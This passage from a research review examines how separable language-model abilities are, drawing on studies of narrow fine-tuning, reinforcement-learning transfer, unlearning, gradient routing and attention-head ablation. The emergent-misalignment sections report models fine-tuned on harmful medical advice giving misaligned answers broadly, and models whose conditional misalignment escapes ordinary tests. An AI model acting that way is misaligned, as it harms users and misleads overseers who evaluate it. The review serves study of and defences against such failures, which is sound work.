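Even after training, changes to a model can affect its loss and abilities differently. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) varied a routing setting in a trained model with 35 billion parameters. The value with the lowest perplexity scored 1.1 points lower on MMLU than the value with the best MMLU score, which had 1.8% higher perplexity. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) removed 8 of the 32 experts in each layer of a model whose router spread tokens almost evenly among them. Perplexity improved, but the model lost abilities that perplexity did not measure. Mathematics and knowledge depended on different experts, so the choice of which experts to remove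 favoured one or the other.

Networks can therefore reach the same loss with different mixtures of memory and reasoning, and developers have several ways to change the mixture. More total parameters favour memory. More active computation per token favours reasoning, as does enough training text for each parameter. Depth, learning rate, starting weights and weight decay also affect the mixture, though less predictably. Another possible method is to start with a shallow network and add layers during training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which this changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

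These are mostly decisions about pretraining as a whole, and they shift broad groups of abilities at once. Choosing text from a single field is more specific but can still make a model worse at part of that field. When Peng and colleagues continued training their best model on well-rated legal documents, its perplexity on legal text rose only slightly, from 7.92 to 8.06. Its score on MMLU's international law questions rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, but its score on professional law fell from 33.9% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

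## Separability: why training on one narrow behaviour can change others

Side effects like those of Peng and colleagues' legal training matter to anyone who wants to change one ability and leave the rest alone. Separability is the degree to which a developer can do that, and at what cost. People who call abilities inseparable may mean any of three things:

- Impossibility: no training can change one ability alone.
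- Cost: changing one ability alone takes more data, computation or care than changing several together.
- Default: ordinary training on one ability also changes others, unless the developer takes steps to prevent it.

Compression gives no reason to think it's impossible to change one ability without changing others. A developer can keep the old model, train a copy of it on medical questions, and add a small classifier that sends medical questions to the copy. Apart from the classifier's mistakes, the combined system differs from the old model only on medical questions. This takes twice the storage, but an argument about the shortest code can show only that the system has a long description, not that it can't be built. Some abilities inherently depend on others, as algebra depends on arithmetic, but that would be just as true in a network that shared nothing internally. At most, compression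 supports the claim that keeping abilities separate takes more storage and, if training favours short descriptions, the claim that training doesn't separate them by default.

### The price of a condition

A rule that applies everywhere needs no condition. A rule that applies only in one domain has to include a description of the domain. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmful medical advice, and the model already represents about a million features of text, including "harmful" and "medical". Picking out one feature in a million takes about 20 bits. Allow another 10 bits for each number that a rule needs. Two rules then fit the training examples equally well:

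| | Give harmful advice | Give harmful advice if the question is medical |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the behaviour | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Set its strength | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Pick out the domain | none | 20 bits |
| Set how medical a question must be | none | 10 bits |
| Total | 30 bits | 60 bits |

Every training example is medical, so the condition never improves a prediction, and a two-part code is 30 bits shorter with the general rule than with the conditional one. Solomonoff's weighting of programs therefore gives the general rule about a billion times as much weight.

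The general rule loses its advantage once the data contain enough contrasting examples. If the developer adds ordinary, helpful answers about cooking and tax, the general rule needs 2 extra bits for each because it predicts harmful ones. The conditional rule takes 30 more bits to describe, so the rules tie after 15 such answers, and beyond that the conditional rule gives the shorter code. The example therefore makes it plausible that a model learns the general rule by default, but it gives little support to the claim that separating the behaviours takes much capacity, since 30 bits is trivial in a network that holds billions. The conditional rule would need more bits for a domain that the model doesn't already represent, or one with unclear boundaries. For example, "forecasting wars but not planning them" takes longer to describe than "medicine".

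A narrow change can even take fewer bits to specify than a general one. A network that has learned the same English separately in eight vocabularies, like those of Howe and Wingate, would need eight edits for a general change but only one for a narrow change. How far the effects of narrow training spread therefore suggests how much a network shares across contexts, but doesn't prove it, because gradient descent doesn't minimise the number of bits needed to specify a change.

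### Harmful advice that spreads

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why models learn the general behaviour when the narrow one would fit the data.

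In initial experiments, a 48-layer chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice from other fields was mixed in and only a sixth of the data was bad advice. The general misalignment disappeared at a dilution of one to twelve, but at that dilution the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

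The researchers got better results by writing parallel questions in other fields and penalizing the model for answering them differently from the original chat model. They measured the difference by KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's answers using the other's probabilities. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned, and it gives that advice no less often. If the penalty was too small, however, the model only appeared narrow, and scaling up the weights it had learned brought the general misalignment back.

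Soligo and colleagues trained both kinds of solution in three sizes, all at the model's 24th layer. The smallest was a single vector added to the activations. The other two were low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a layer while its original weights stay fixed. They then compared the general and narrow solutions in three ways:

- Efficiency: they rescaled each solution and measured its loss on the medical training data at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights, even when each solution had its own best scale.
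- Stability: they replaced the learned weights *x* with √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*, and raised ε. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in every comparison.
- Persistence: they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model drifted back to the general one and became broadly misaligned.

Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to lead to the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. No run was clearly better aligned in general at an equal or lower training loss. All of this supports the default claim.

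### Objections to the case

A model that misbehaves everywhere predicts bad medical advice better than one that misbehaves only in medicine. The researchers suggested that this is because the narrow model can't always tell whether a question is medical. A question about an aching jaw could be medical or dental, so the narrow model has to split its probability between bad and good answers. If it is 95% confident that a question is medical, and would otherwise almost never give the bad answer, it loses 0.074 bits on that answer, or about 440 bits over 6,000 examples. At 10% confidence it loses 3.3 bits on a single answer. The general model avoids this loss because it gives bad answers on any topic. If this explanation is right, restricting the misbehaviour to medicine lengthens both parts of the two-part code, because the restriction takes bits to describe and makes the predictions slightly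 worse.

Another reader objected that models recognize medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. But the penalty applies when the model treats a question from another field as medical, so some hedging is plausible. The researchers called their explanation a hypothesis. It predicts that the narrow model will be less confident in bad advice on questions that seem less medical, which should be easy to check.

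The lower loss is also partly expected, because the narrow model had to satisfy an additional penalty, which usually makes the original objective harder to meet. For the same reason, some drift is expected once the penalty is removed. The direction of the drift is more informative, because the model became generally misaligned when it could have settled on a better narrow solution.

The size of the adapters is a more serious limitation. A single vector added at one layer can't detect whether the topic is medicine, so a behaviour can be limited to medicine only through the way later layers respond to the vector. Larger updates have more room to encode such conditions. Soligo and colleagues report similar results with adapters in every layer, but these results may not apply when a developer trains all of a model's weights on billions of tokens.

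Their result also concerns what a model is disposed to do. The chat model could already write bad advice on any subject, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to do so. It may not be possible to turn on an ability such as proving theorems with a single change like this, so one can't assume that abilities spread as easily as bad conduct.

Preventing the spread can take little extra effort. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice.

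| Method | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the medical data itself | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected examples excluded refusals and were those that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. Mixing them into the training data reduced general misalignment by 94% on average across four harmful datasets and left the narrow behaviour intact. This is close to the imaginary example, in which a few contrasting answers make the condition worth learning. Soligo and colleagues had much less success with mixing, perhaps because they used advice from other fields rather than general instructions. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that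 models trained on mixed data can learn a condition that ordinary tests miss, and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful part of their training.

The KL penalty in the table also weakened the medical behaviour, because Kaczér's group applied it to the medical answers. It can also block a harmless new skill. The group fine-tuned models on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%, but with the penalty the models learned nothing. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, another unfamiliar task. So a developer who protects other abilities by keeping a model close to its old behaviour may prevent it from learning something that contradicts that behaviour.

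Two traits can also be separated when they occur together in every example. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to always use capitals, the models later wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals. The instruction already accounted for the capitals, so training didn't need to change the weights to produce them.

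### Training on mathematics or code alone

Some improvements in ability look like changes in disposition. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. No method of arithmetic fits into 208 bits, so the model must already have had one, and the update presumably made the model use it more reliably. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so nobody knows what else the update changed.

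Larger updates do change other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
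| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two methods gave similar gains in mathematics, but reinforcement learning raised scores on every other test, while fine-tuning lowered them on four of the six. Shared structure in the base model can't explain this difference, because both methods started from the same model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which favours solutions close to its existing behaviour, whereas fine-tuning on another model's answers can move it arbitrarily far from that behaviour. The paper found that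 forgetting depended on how far the model had moved, measured by KL divergence on the new task.

The improvements in Huan's table don't extend to every model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) saw hardly any transfer when they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Programming and science scores barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *GCPO* (2026), training on mathematics lowered the 9-billion-parameter GLM4's score for using software tools by 15 points, while several variants of the training improved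 programming.

Even the choice of mathematics problems can reverse the effect. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on competition problems or on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
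| Base | Competition problems | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 24.1 |
| Base | Countdown | 67.2 | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.1 |
| Base | Both | 72.0 | 66.5 | 62.0 | 22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | None | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 20.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Countdown | 72.4 | 79.9 | 61.2 | 26.8 |

Training on competition problems raised the score on HumanEval by 12 points and lowered the score on MBPP, the other Python test, by 26. It is more likely that the model stopped giving answers in the form one of the tests expects than that it became both better and worse at Python. The same group found that the base model, after training on code, often answered other tasks in the wrong format. The collapse after training on Countdown nearly disappears in the model that could already follow instructions, and adding competition problems to the training also reverses most of it. Much of what looks like interference between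 abilities may therefore be damage to habits that many tests depend on. Gains can be equally superficial. Planning rose from 10.7 to more than 65 under both of Huan's methods, which suggests that the base model had mostly lacked a way of presenting its answers.

Some transfer is harder to dismiss. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model post-trained only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard olympiad problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. Transfer can also be mostly one-way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics, but training with automatic checks of whether answers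 were correct brought only limited gains on open-ended requests.

Training on a narrow set of tasks may teach a model a way of working that carries over to others. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks from their company, Surge AI. It improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 5 to 20 points. In the attempts they compared, the original model had often dropped a requirement or broken something that used to work, while the trained model implemented the whole specification and tested its work against it. All six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work, so we can't tell from them whether other abilities suffered. But the company's earlier training on office tasks, with no programming, had raised another model's score on one of the six, SWE-Bench Pro,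 from 20.5% to 26.3%. A general disposition to finish tasks carefully also takes less information to describe than one that applies only to Python.

### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues propose a theory in which training on one task can improve or harm performance on another. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and assume that reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that earn rewards in training, in their original proportions. For example, a model might approach a scheduling puzzle with algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and guesswork 20%, when only search works. If training on mathematics rewards algebra and search equally, guesswork disappears and search rises to 37.5% (30/80). If training rewards algebra alone, search disappears and the model can no longer solve the puzzle. The strategies that survive on the puzzle depend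 on which training problems the model represents as similar to it, so the same training can help one model and harm another.

The evidence from real answers fits this only partly. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before training on mathematics, and another 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether the original model lacked these strategies or used them only rarely.

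According to the theory, separability depends on the range of problems in training. A developer who trains on mathematics can protect search by including problems that require it, much as contrasting examples protected models from general misalignment. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks whose reasoning resembles that of the training data. When abilities overlap, the choice of training data may have only a modest effect on the profile. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compares training on mathematics alone with training on code alone. The mathematics version scored 83.1 on a mathematics competition and 68.6 in programming, while the code version scored 79.2 and 70.8, about four points lower in mathematics and two points higher in programming.

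### Rewards for correct answers

Fine-tuning on written solutions still minimizes the length of a text, although the text is narrower than in base training. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers has a different objective. The model writes its own solutions, a checker scores them, and training raises the expected score:

E[R(*y*)], with *y* drawn from the model's own answers

This formula doesn't include the probability of any human text. Suppose that people solve a problem in eight equally common ways. The best predictor of their solutions gives each a probability of 1/8 and needs 3 bits to encode any of them. A model that always writes the same one of the eight gets the full reward, but it gives the other seven a probability of zero, so it can't encode them. Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which preserves some of its ability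 to predict text, but Mehta and colleagues didn't use one.

A reward can be designed to measure compression. *RLP* (2025) trains a model to write out a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and the reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the thought raises that token's probability. A thought that raises it from 1/8 to 1/2 earns 2 bits. Maximizing this reward is the same as making thoughts useful for compression, so the argument about varied text would still apply, though it doesn't apply to a reward for passing a test.

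Ordinary rewards also carry little information. Morris and colleagues point out that scoring *k* answers to a problem as right or wrong provides at most *k* bits. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem. If each score was simply right or wrong, the total was at most 1.6 million bits. A base model with 14 billion parameters holds roughly 14 billion bits, based on the estimate of about one bit per parameter from requential coding. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on this scale mostly redirects what the base model has already learned. If so, structure that formed under compression pressure can still explain why training on puzzles helps with mathematics, even though the reward has nothing to do with compression.

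That explanation weakens as reinforcement learning grows. A model could learn methods that its training text never contained if it had thousands of times as many scored attempts, or if rewards gave credit for each part of a long task. A reward for correct code does not favour methods that also help to predict recipes or court judgments. A preference for small or simple changes to the weights might still lead the model to reuse methods it already has, but the developer's choice of tasks would determine which abilities have to share them. Benchmark scores could continue to rise together only because developers train on every skill that the benchmarks test, which is the contingent explanation.

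## Removing one ability and measuring what goes with it

The last premise of the compression argument is that targeted training cannot separate tasks that share structure. Removing an ability tests this more directly than adding one. When narrow training affects other tasks, the model may have learned a broader habit than the developer intended, but deleting part of the model shows which tasks depended on that part. If invoices and physics problems use the same arithmetic module, deleting it should ruin both, whereas if each has its own, a researcher could delete one and leave the other intact. The damage to one ability when a researcher removes the other would measure how much the two share.

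Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, express this damage as a ratio:

ρ = log(PPL after / PPL before, on other text) / log(PPL after / PPL before, on the target)

PPL is perplexity, so ρ compares the extra bits per token on the two kinds of text. If a removal adds 2 bits per token on the target and 0.5 on other text, ρ is 0.25. ρ is 0 if the removal doesn't affect performance on other text, and 1 if it hurts performance equally on both. But ρ measures sharing only if the method deletes the target and does no needless harm elsewhere, and most methods don't meet both conditions.

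### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is further training that removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Su and colleagues built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten subject areas, and unlearned each one separately. The table gives their results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages. The values of ρ are calculated from the average perplexities.

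| Text | Perplexity multiplied by | ρ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 1 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 0.78 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 0.52 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The accuracy figures make it hard to believe that unrelated subjects share about half their structure, as a ρ of 0.52 would imply if taken at face value. Perplexity on other subjects more than doubled, but accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, so the model had mostly become worse at predicting text without losing the facts. It had also kept most of the facts it was supposed to forget.

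Gradient ascent has no term that protects other text. Two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set itself by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. For every method and both models in the study, average damage was still largest on the forget set, smaller on other text about the same subject, and smallest on other subjects. The size of the damage depended heavily on the method.

Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning, using features such as the distance between the two sets of texts. For Llama with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained about 82% of the variation in damage on subjects left out of the predictor's training. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise finds the most damage in retained examples whose representations lie closest to the forget set, and protects those examples by training on them more often. This pattern is consistent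 with subjects sharing structure inside the model. But changing a network's answer to one input tends to change its answers to similar inputs anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much structure two subjects share.

### Deleted or only suppressed

To test whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, researchers fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten material and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a small model trained on Wikipedia, after removing biology with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the material to be forgotten. The model returned to its original loss on biology after 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens of biology text. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed 325 steps to reach the same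 loss.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every possible next token in forbidden text. Fine-tuning on 512 passages reversed most of the effect.

If a method suppresses an ability without removing it, finding little damage to other abilities is poor evidence that they are separate from it. A model that refuses every question about viruses still has its other abilities, but it also still has its knowledge of virology.

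### Confining knowledge while the network learns it

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which weights each piece of training data may change, so they don't have to search the finished network for the knowledge to delete. The whole network still takes part in every prediction, but a mask blocks training adjustments outside the region chosen for that data. After training, the researchers delete the region chosen for the unwanted knowledge and briefly fine-tune the network on other text to repair it.

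They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, directing the updates from 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first did more harm to ordinary web text than to texts on virology:

| | Rise in loss, virology | Rise in loss, web text | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 | 1.15 |
| After repair, then retraining on two virology texts | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.18 |

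The repair took only 32 steps of training on web text. From the first row alone, a researcher would have concluded that virology was inseparable from everything else. The remaining loss on virology was still 0.171 without the 20 tokens, so it wasn't confined to them.

Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. In another model, they directed only the token "California" to one entry of the network's internal vectors. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Cloud and colleagues suggest that features learned for the chosen tokens also help to predict related text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest doesn't learn those features again. If so, absorption is a small example of the reuse that the argument from compression predicts. The networks with cloned vocabularies didn't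 show this reuse, but their forms had no tokens in common.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved part so that the network learned to work without it. They trained on the rest as usual, updating all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

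They report each result as the amount of computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. After the deletion, the model did as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computation. The figure was 95% for culture, geography and history, and 62% for medicine, chemistry and the environment. Leaving the biology articles out of training, the usual form of data filtering, lowered the figure for medicine, chemistry and the environment by only 7%. Most of the 38% drop after the deletion therefore isn't an unavoidable result of learning less biology. Some of it may come from absorption, because medical articles contain biology too, and the reserved weights probably took up part of what the network learned from them.

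The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much keeping knowledge separate hinders learning. Before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Training on biology could use the rest of the network but couldn't adjust it, which made learning much less efficient. The small size of the reserved part may also have contributed. With looser masks, the model learned biology far better and still lost most of it on deletion. The deletion was also hard to undo. Under strict masking, relearning biology took 350 steps, seven times as many as after RMU.

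Separating abilities seems to get easier as models grow, at least among small models. Shilov and colleagues trained networks on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish stories unlabelled so these could change any weight. In the largest network, the part left after removal learned only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary network would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily as the networks grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

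Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each layer a large core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on text from one of these fields always updated that field's module but only sometimes updated the core. Switching off a module removed the model's ability in that field about as thoroughly as never training on the field. The modules also worked in combination, although the network had not trained with all of them active at once.

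As the models grew, their performance in the removed fields fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size, while their retained abilities stayed close to it. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any field mostly by learning general language, whereas a larger model gains more from knowledge specific to the field. If they are right, scale adds knowledge that is easier to separate. But they ran each of the largest sizes only once, and they measured prediction loss, which may mostly reflect names and facts in specialist text. They also didn't test the models after post-training.

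*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. When a detector flags an unwanted behaviour, only a removable set of extra weights learns from it, at double strength.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edit a trained model without listing what it should forget. They sort its weights by how much of the training text depends on them. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when one moves the weights in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in a direction that hardly matters for any other text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions that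 matter for many passages therefore have higher average curvature than those that matter for only one.

The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. In three of its later layers, they kept the components that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the flatter ones. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, and afterwards only 3.4%. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, or about 0.26 bits per token. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

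| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model got worse at mathematics mainly because it made calculation errors. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same steps as before the edit and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its computer science score barely changed. It kept nearly all of its knowledge of the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, while its accuracy at naming the heads of companies fell by 78%.

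Arithmetic, the obvious candidate for a widely shared module, fell along with recall of memorized text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has either memorized its sums or uses narrow, specialized directions for exact calculation. Either would count against a general module that serves many domains. However, average curvature depends on how often a direction matters in the sample, so a module used for every invoice and every physics problem would still look flat if only one token in a thousand required a sum. The edit separates what is used in common text from what is used in rare text, which isn't quite the same as separating shared machinery from specialized machinery.

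Later work confirms that the choice of sample matters. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on photographs, a tenth of which had wrong labels that the networks could only memorize. In one late layer, the method separated the memorized labels clearly when the researchers computed curvature from correctly labelled images, but much less clearly when they included the mislabelled ones. In some layers, it did not separate them. When the researchers made a network memorize images of random noise, an edit to its first layer removed most of that memory with little other damage, but no edit to the last layer did.

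They also trained small transformers on regression problems until the networks had memorized the training problems and become worse at new ones. Deleting the flat directions from a layer's neurons restored about half of the lost ability but made the networks worse at the memorized problems. The same edit to the layer's attention heads only hurt performance. *CrispEdit* (2026) instead puts new information in the flat directions, so that it disturbs existing abilities as little as possible.

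### Facts and skills

The evidence for clean and lasting removal comes mainly from experiments on factual knowledge. Biology articles contain many facts that other subjects rarely need, and even an ideal compressor would save little space by merging them with other knowledge. Removing them cleanly is therefore compatible with the argument from compression. Removing arithmetic or programming would be a harder test, since many tasks may depend on them. Among the localization experiments, the one that removed Lisp comes closest to this test, but the rest of its training data included other programming languages, so the model lost one language rather than the ability to program.

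Studies of attention heads offer the best evidence on general skills. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random groups of heads in six Llama and Qwen models, recorded the models' scores, and used a regression to estimate each head's effect on them. They then switched off the five heads with the largest estimated effect on a skill, out of the 512 to 1,920 heads in each model.

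| Skill | Fall in the skill, in points | Fall on general benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 23–61 | 0.2–1.3 |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 7–49 | 0.7–3.7 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, two attention heads accounted for most of the drop in the mathematics score. An earlier study had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing heads chosen for their effect on word problems also lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60 points, so both tests rely on heads that reading comprehension hardly uses.

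However, Bair and colleagues had first excluded the heads they call universal. Switching off one of these in the same model lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. The small side effects in the table therefore partly reflect their choice of heads. The specialized heads are also not enough for the skill, since a model with little else performs poorly. A skill like arithmetic seems to use both specialized and shared parts, and the damage to other skills depends on which part is removed.

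A part of the model that two tests both depend on may have little to do with the abilities they are meant to measure. In two smaller Llama models, switching off one attention head lowered scores on both a general exam and a test of hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing, but left performance on other language tasks intact. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions.

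Attempts to unlearn programming give different results depending on the method. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports that deleting selected neurons could remove mathematics and preserve Python. Trying to remove Python and preserve mathematics the same way made the model produce nonsense, even when only 0.01% of its neurons were deleted. This suggests that programming is deeply entangled with the model's other abilities. Another method in the study, which detects when a query calls for a skill and withholds it, suppressed either skill with negligible harm to general knowledge. That result is weaker evidence about entanglement, because withholding a skill doesn't delete it.

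*Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a demanding Python test to zero, using school mathematics as the retain set. That score does not show whether the model lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), which pruned neurons to remove coding, left the same question open. Relearning tests could help answer it, but they are much rarer for skills than for facts.

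Removing part of a model can even improve a skill. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for up to three heads whose removal would help on a given task, then tested the removals on new questions. Arithmetic in the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other eleven combinations of model and task gained about 1 to 6 points.

Their simplified theory shows how successful training could produce such a head. Suppose one task should ignore an input, while another should multiply it by 2. If a network must use one multiplier for both, the best compromise is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each task. Deleting the head that applies the multiplier lowers the first task's error to 0 and raises the second's to 4. Both tasks share this head, but removing it harms only the second. Damage is therefore an imperfect measure of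 sharing even when the removal is clean, because it measures how much a part helps a task minus how much it interferes.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

Small collateral damage is stronger evidence than large collateral damage. If biology stays deleted under retraining and the rest of the network still works, then a network can have the other abilities without biology, and the researchers know what it took to build one. Large damage shows only that one method failed to produce such a network. The damage from gradient ascent and the damage in the unrepaired virology model, for example, had little to do with shared knowledge.

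Gradient routing forces a network to keep knowledge separate, so a successful experiment can show that separation is possible and how much performance is lost, but not how an ordinary network stores the same knowledge. To learn that, researchers have to remove abilities from networks trained in the ordinary way.

Measuring the effect of sharing itself would require comparing networks that differ only in how much their abilities overlap. The networks should have the same training text, the same removal method and the same effort spent repairing their other abilities. They should also be missing the same amount of the target ability after an attempt to relearn it. A network that never learned the target would be a useful baseline because, as Cloud and colleagues point out, removing an ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it.

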